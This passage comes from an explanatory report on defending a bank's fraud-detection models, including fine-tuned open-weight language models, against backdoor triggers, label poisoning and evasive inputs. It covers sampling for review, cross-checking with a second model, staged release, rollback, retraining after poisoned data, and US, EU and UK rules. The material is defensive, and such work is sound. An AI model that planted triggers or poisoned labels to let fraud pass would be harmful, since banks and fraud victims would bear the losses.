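With a 1% sample, 200 triggered frauds and investigators who recognise every fraud they review, the chance of catching at least one triggered fraud is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If investigators recognise only half of the frauds they review, the chance falls to about 63%.

The bank approves about 9,975,000 payments a month, so a 1% sample is 99,750, or 3,325 a day. At two minutes each, the reviews take 3,325 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 21 people. At €30 an hour, the reviews cost nearly €100,000, about as much as the loss from the triggered frauds. The backdoor is responsible for only €60,000 of that loss, because a clean model would have caught 120 of the 200 frauds.

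Investigators probably need to find at least two triggered frauds before they can spot a pattern, because a single fraud with an odd phrase in the reference field looks like any other. The sample would contain about 41 missed frauds a month, only two of them triggered.

| Share reviewed | Payments a month | Chance of seeing at least one | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,975 | 18% | 2% |
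| 1% | 99,750 | 87% | 60% |
| 2% | 199,500 | 98% | 91% |

Customers' reports will often reveal more. If the victims reported fraud as quickly as Ant International's customers, about 131 of the 200 reports would arrive within 30 days. Random review is more useful for frauds that nobody reports, such as those from accounts the fraudster opened. It also lets the bank estimate how much fraud it misses without relying on customers to complain. Finding 41 frauds in a 1% sample suggests about 4,100 in total, with a standard error of 640.

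The bank can get more from the same work by sampling some payments more heavily. Suppose 5% of approved payments are for €400 or more. Reviewing a tenth of those takes half as much work as the 1% sample and would turn up about 20 of the triggered frauds. A fraudster who learned of this would keep payments just below €400, so the bank still needs to sample some smaller payments.

### When two models fail together

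Suppose the bank also trains an XGBoost model from scratch that catches 60% of frauds and flags 19,000 legitimate payments a month, as the first model does. If the XGBoost model doesn't respond to the trigger, it flags about 120 of the 200 triggered frauds. Blocking everything that either model flags could double the number of legitimate payments blocked. The bank can instead send investigators the payments that only the XGBoost model flags. There are at most about 25,000 of these a month, a quarter of the size of the random sample, and they include about 120 triggered frauds, compared with two in the random sample.

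This works only if the two models don't share the weakness under attack, and they may share more than the bank realises:

| What the models share | What can defeat both |
|---|---|
| A base model | An inherited backdoor, or evasion developed on the public weights |
| Training labels | Frauds labelled as legitimate |
| Fields extracted by one language model | A wrong merchant name or a missing risk factor |
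| A server or signing key | Replacement of both files |

Labels are the hardest to separate, because both models have to learn from the bank's own record of fraud. The bank could train one model only on cases investigators have confirmed, or use each vendor's data in only one of the two models.

Models that seem unrelated can still make the same mistakes. *When AI Meets Wall Street* lists fraud-detection ensembles, which combine several models, among the systems that attackers can fool with inputs developed on a surrogate model. In the loan tests by Djilani and colleagues, attacks built on a conventional neural network also worked well against XGBoost.

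The bank can measure part of the overlap by running the XGBoost model on the 4,000 ordinary frauds that the fine-tuned model misses each month. If the two models' errors were independent, XGBoost would catch about 2,400 of them. If it catches only 800, the two models tend to miss the same frauds. Even a high catch rate doesn't rule out a shared backdoor, because ordinary frauds don't contain the trigger.

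### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a new version scores a small random share of payments while the old version handles the rest. If only the new version has the backdoor and it scores 5% of payments for a month, about ten of the 200 triggered frauds reach it, and the backdoor costs about €3,000 instead of €60,000.

A month at 5% of traffic is long enough to notice a general failure. The new version would see about 500 frauds and normally catch 300. If its recall had dropped to 40%, it would catch 200, and the bank would see the difference once customers had reported the missed frauds. The bank would not notice the backdoor, which lowers the number of frauds caught from 300 to 294. A patient attacker would also wait for the full release before using the trigger.

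To roll back to an earlier version, the bank needs that version's adapter, base model, threshold, tokenizer and code for computing features, and it should practise loading them together. Two years of monthly adapters the size of Mastercard's would take up less than 3 gigabytes. The bank also needs the training data and labels as they stood at each release, because it may have to repeat the training. An older adapter has been trained on fewer examples of recent fraud, and the earlier version will have the same backdoor if the backdoor came from the base model.

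### Recovering from poisoned data

Deleting the poisoned rows from the database doesn't clean a model that has already trained on them. With plain gradient descent, the weights after T training steps are

θ_T = θ₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, η is the learning rate and each g is the gradient from one batch of rows. Deleting a row after training doesn't change any of these terms. Subtracting that row's gradients wouldn't fully remove its effect, because training computed every later gradient from weights that the row had already shifted. In the earlier example with 250 false rows, the deployed model would keep passing frauds with the pattern until the bank retrained it.

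Suppose a vendor's false rows entered the training data in April and the bank discovers them in July. Where the bank has to restart depends on how it trains:

| Situation | How the bank recovers |
|---|---|
| A new adapter from the same base each month | Train a new adapter on cleaned data |
| Training continued from the previous month's weights | Go back to the March weights and repeat the later months with cleaned data |
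| False rows in the context of a tabular foundation model | Restore a clean context, with no training |
| A backdoor in the base model | Choose another base and train a new adapter |

The right checkpoint to restore is the latest one saved before the model trained on the first bad row, because a later one may pass the usual tests and still contain the poison. If the bank doesn't know when the poisoning began, it has to go back further, which mainly takes more computing time as long as it has kept the data.

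The cleaned data must also exclude wrong labels that the poisoned model caused. Between April and July, the model passed frauds with the vendor's pattern, and the bank labelled them legitimate unless someone reported them. These wrong labels remain after the bank deletes the vendor's rows. To find them, the bank can run the retrained model over all payments since April and have investigators check the ones the model would now block. The bank also has to retrain any other model that learned from the same labels, including the XGBoost model.

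### Binding rules and guidance

Official texts on model risk differ in force, and many that people cite as requirements are only advice. As of December 2026, the main ones for a bank or payment firm are:

| Text | Whom it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Revised model risk guidance (US) | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Guidance |
| 36-hour incident rule (US) | Banks | Binding |
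| Digital Operational Resilience Act (EU) | Banks, payment firms, insurers and others | Binding |
| AI Act (EU) | Providers and users of AI systems | Binding, with start dates up to August 2028 |
| Operational resilience rules (UK) | Banks, insurers, payment firms and others | Binding |
| Model risk principles, SS1/23 (UK) | Banks approved to use their own capital models | Supervisory expectations |
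| NIST AI 100-2; CISA and NSA papers (US) | Anyone | Voluntary |

### American rules

On 17 April, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which had been the American guidance on model risk since 2011. The other two federal banking agencies issued the same text, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the older documents it withdrew, including a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

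SR 26-2 says that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", but the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Under the good practice the guidance describes, a bank normally validates a model before first using it, compares its outputs with actual outcomes, has independent experts challenge it, and keeps an inventory of its models. The bank also considers the combined risk of models that rely on the same data or methods, which would include two fraud models trained on the same labels.

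The guidance covers AI models except generative and agentic ones, so it applies to a conventional fraud scorer but not to a language model that writes case summaries. It doesn't define "generative", which leaves it unclear whether a Llama model fine-tuned to return only a fraud score is covered. The guidance says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything left out. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece, argues that the agencies left generative AI out because it changes too quickly for a fixed framework, not necessarily because it needs no governance.

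Further rules may follow. The OCC announced in April that the agencies would ask banks how they use AI, though The Daily Record (2026) notes that this request imposes no new rules. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, now have a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that their examiners may use when inspecting AI.

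Banks must report a serious breach to their regulators within 36 hours, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026). Malware that spread from the training machine into payment systems could well count as serious, but a backdoor that lets through an extra €60,000 of fraud a month probably wouldn't.

### DORA and the AI Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied since January 2025. It has no special rules for AI, but it covers a fraud classifier and its server. It makes the bank's management body responsible for technology risk and requires the bank to list its systems and their dependencies, test them, keep backups and plan for recovery. The bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must also keep a register of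 its contracts for technology services, and contracts that support critical functions must give it rights of access and audit. A bank in the EU would therefore need a tested rollback plan even if its model had never been attacked.

The AI Act is less demanding for this kind of model. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. It also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, without such an exception. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that an insurer's pricing system remains high-risk even if it can also detect fraud, unless the fraud feature is a separate system. A system that only checks whether a health-insurance claim is valid falls outside this category.

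A bank could lose the exception by using its fraud model for something else. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a law firm's reading of the draft guidelines, concludes that fraud detection must be the system's main intended purpose. If the example bank also wanted the classifier to judge whether customers could repay a loan, it would need to reassess whether the exception applied. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version may differ.

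The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the AI Act's Annex III high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, so older accounts of the Act give out-of-date deadlines. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems has appeared, the one on quality management. The Act's duty to support staff in learning about AI already applies, even to firms whose systems are not high-risk.

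### UK rules and voluntary guidance

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its financial regulators apply their existing rules. Under the operational resilience rules, firms identify their important business services and set a maximum tolerable disruption for each. Since 31 March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. If payments are one of those services, a bank should know how it would process them with the classifier switched off.

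The Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets out five principles for how banks should identify, govern, develop and validate models and limit their risk. Unlike the new American guidance, it doesn't exclude generative AI.

Since October 2024, another UK rule has required payment firms to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money by bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. A backdoor that lets these payments through therefore costs the bank money even though the customer authorised them.

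*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025) gives common names to attacks such as poisoning, evasion and model extraction. *AI Data Security* (2025), by CISA, the NSA and partner agencies, recommends tracking where data came from, checking its integrity and controlling who can change it. Both are useful for planning tests. Following them gives a bank evidence to show an examiner, but doesn't prove that it has met DORA or any other binding rule.

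### A free download with no supplier

Rules on suppliers assume that the supplier has duties to the bank under a contract. If the example bank downloads Llama, it accepts a licence, but Meta doesn't promise to fix faults, allow audits or report a breach. If the publisher is a stranger with a new account, there may be nobody to contact.

DORA's contract rules cover ongoing technology services. A one-off download of weights probably isn't such a service, so the register of contracts may have no entry for the bank's most important component. The rest of DORA still applies, because the weights become part of the bank's own systems once it installs them. If the bank pays Hugging Face to host the model, it has a service contract with Hugging Face, but not with the model's maker.

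The American agencies' joint guidance on third-party risk (reported in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking regulators issue joint guidance on third-party risk management*, 2023) defines a third-party relationship as a business arrangement "by contract or otherwise". Whether that includes an anonymous download is debatable. SR 26-2 is clearer in practice because it applies the same principles to "vendor and other third-party products". Under it, the bank should understand how an outside model was designed and what data it was trained on, and should document any changes the bank makes, which would include fine-tuning. For most open-weight models, the bank can't get much information about the training data. The AI Act even exempts makers of general-purpose models with a free and open-source licence from some of the documentation they would otherwise have to give firms that build on those models,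 unless the model poses systemic risk.

The bank therefore has to do the supplier's job itself. It should make an employee responsible for watching for reports of flaws in the base model, keeping the verified copy and deciding when to replace it. Crosman (2026) noted in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* that the Hugging Face intrusion did not directly affect the financial industry. During that intrusion, a bank without a contract would have had to rely on the public disclosure of 16 July, and it might not have checked its files if nobody was responsible for reading the disclosure.

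The bank also has to record what it doesn't know. It can enter "training data undisclosed" in its model inventory, and that gap is a reason to limit what the model can do. For example, the bank might let the model extract merchant names for a separate scorer, but not approve payments by itself.

### Are open weights safer than a vendor's model?

Supporters of open weights argue that the bank can inspect the model, pin a version and keep customer data on its own machines. With a vendor's closed model, the bank usually has to trust the vendor on all of this. The closed model might be a fine-tuned copy of the same open-weight base, with the same backdoor.

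Critics reply that inspection can miss a well-hidden backdoor, and that pinning a model version keeps any backdoor in place until somebody replaces the model. Public weights also let fraudsters develop evasive inputs in private. A vendor can keep its weights secret, employ a security team and accept liability in a contract. But an attacker who breaks into a large vendor could affect many banks at once.

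No published figures compare how often banks suffer incidents through open and closed models, so incident counts can't show which is safer. The answer also depends on the attack. Closed weights make it harder to build a surrogate model, but neither choice stops a fraudster from poisoning the bank's labels.

The strongest argument for open weights is probably that they make recovery easier. If the example bank finds a suspicious phrase in July, it can load the exact model it used in April, run old payments through it with and without the phrase, and see which decisions change. It can then train a new adapter from a checkpoint it trusts. With a vendor's model, the bank may have only the old scores, and the April version may no longer exist. A contract can require the vendor to keep old versions and allow such tests, but the bank has to negotiate that before an incident.

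These advantages depend on staff who can use them. A small bank that downloads a model, never checks it again and leaves its server unpatched would probably be safer with a competent vendor. A large bank with its own engineers has good reason to prefer open weights from a known publisher, as long as limits enforced outside the model restrict which payments it can approve.
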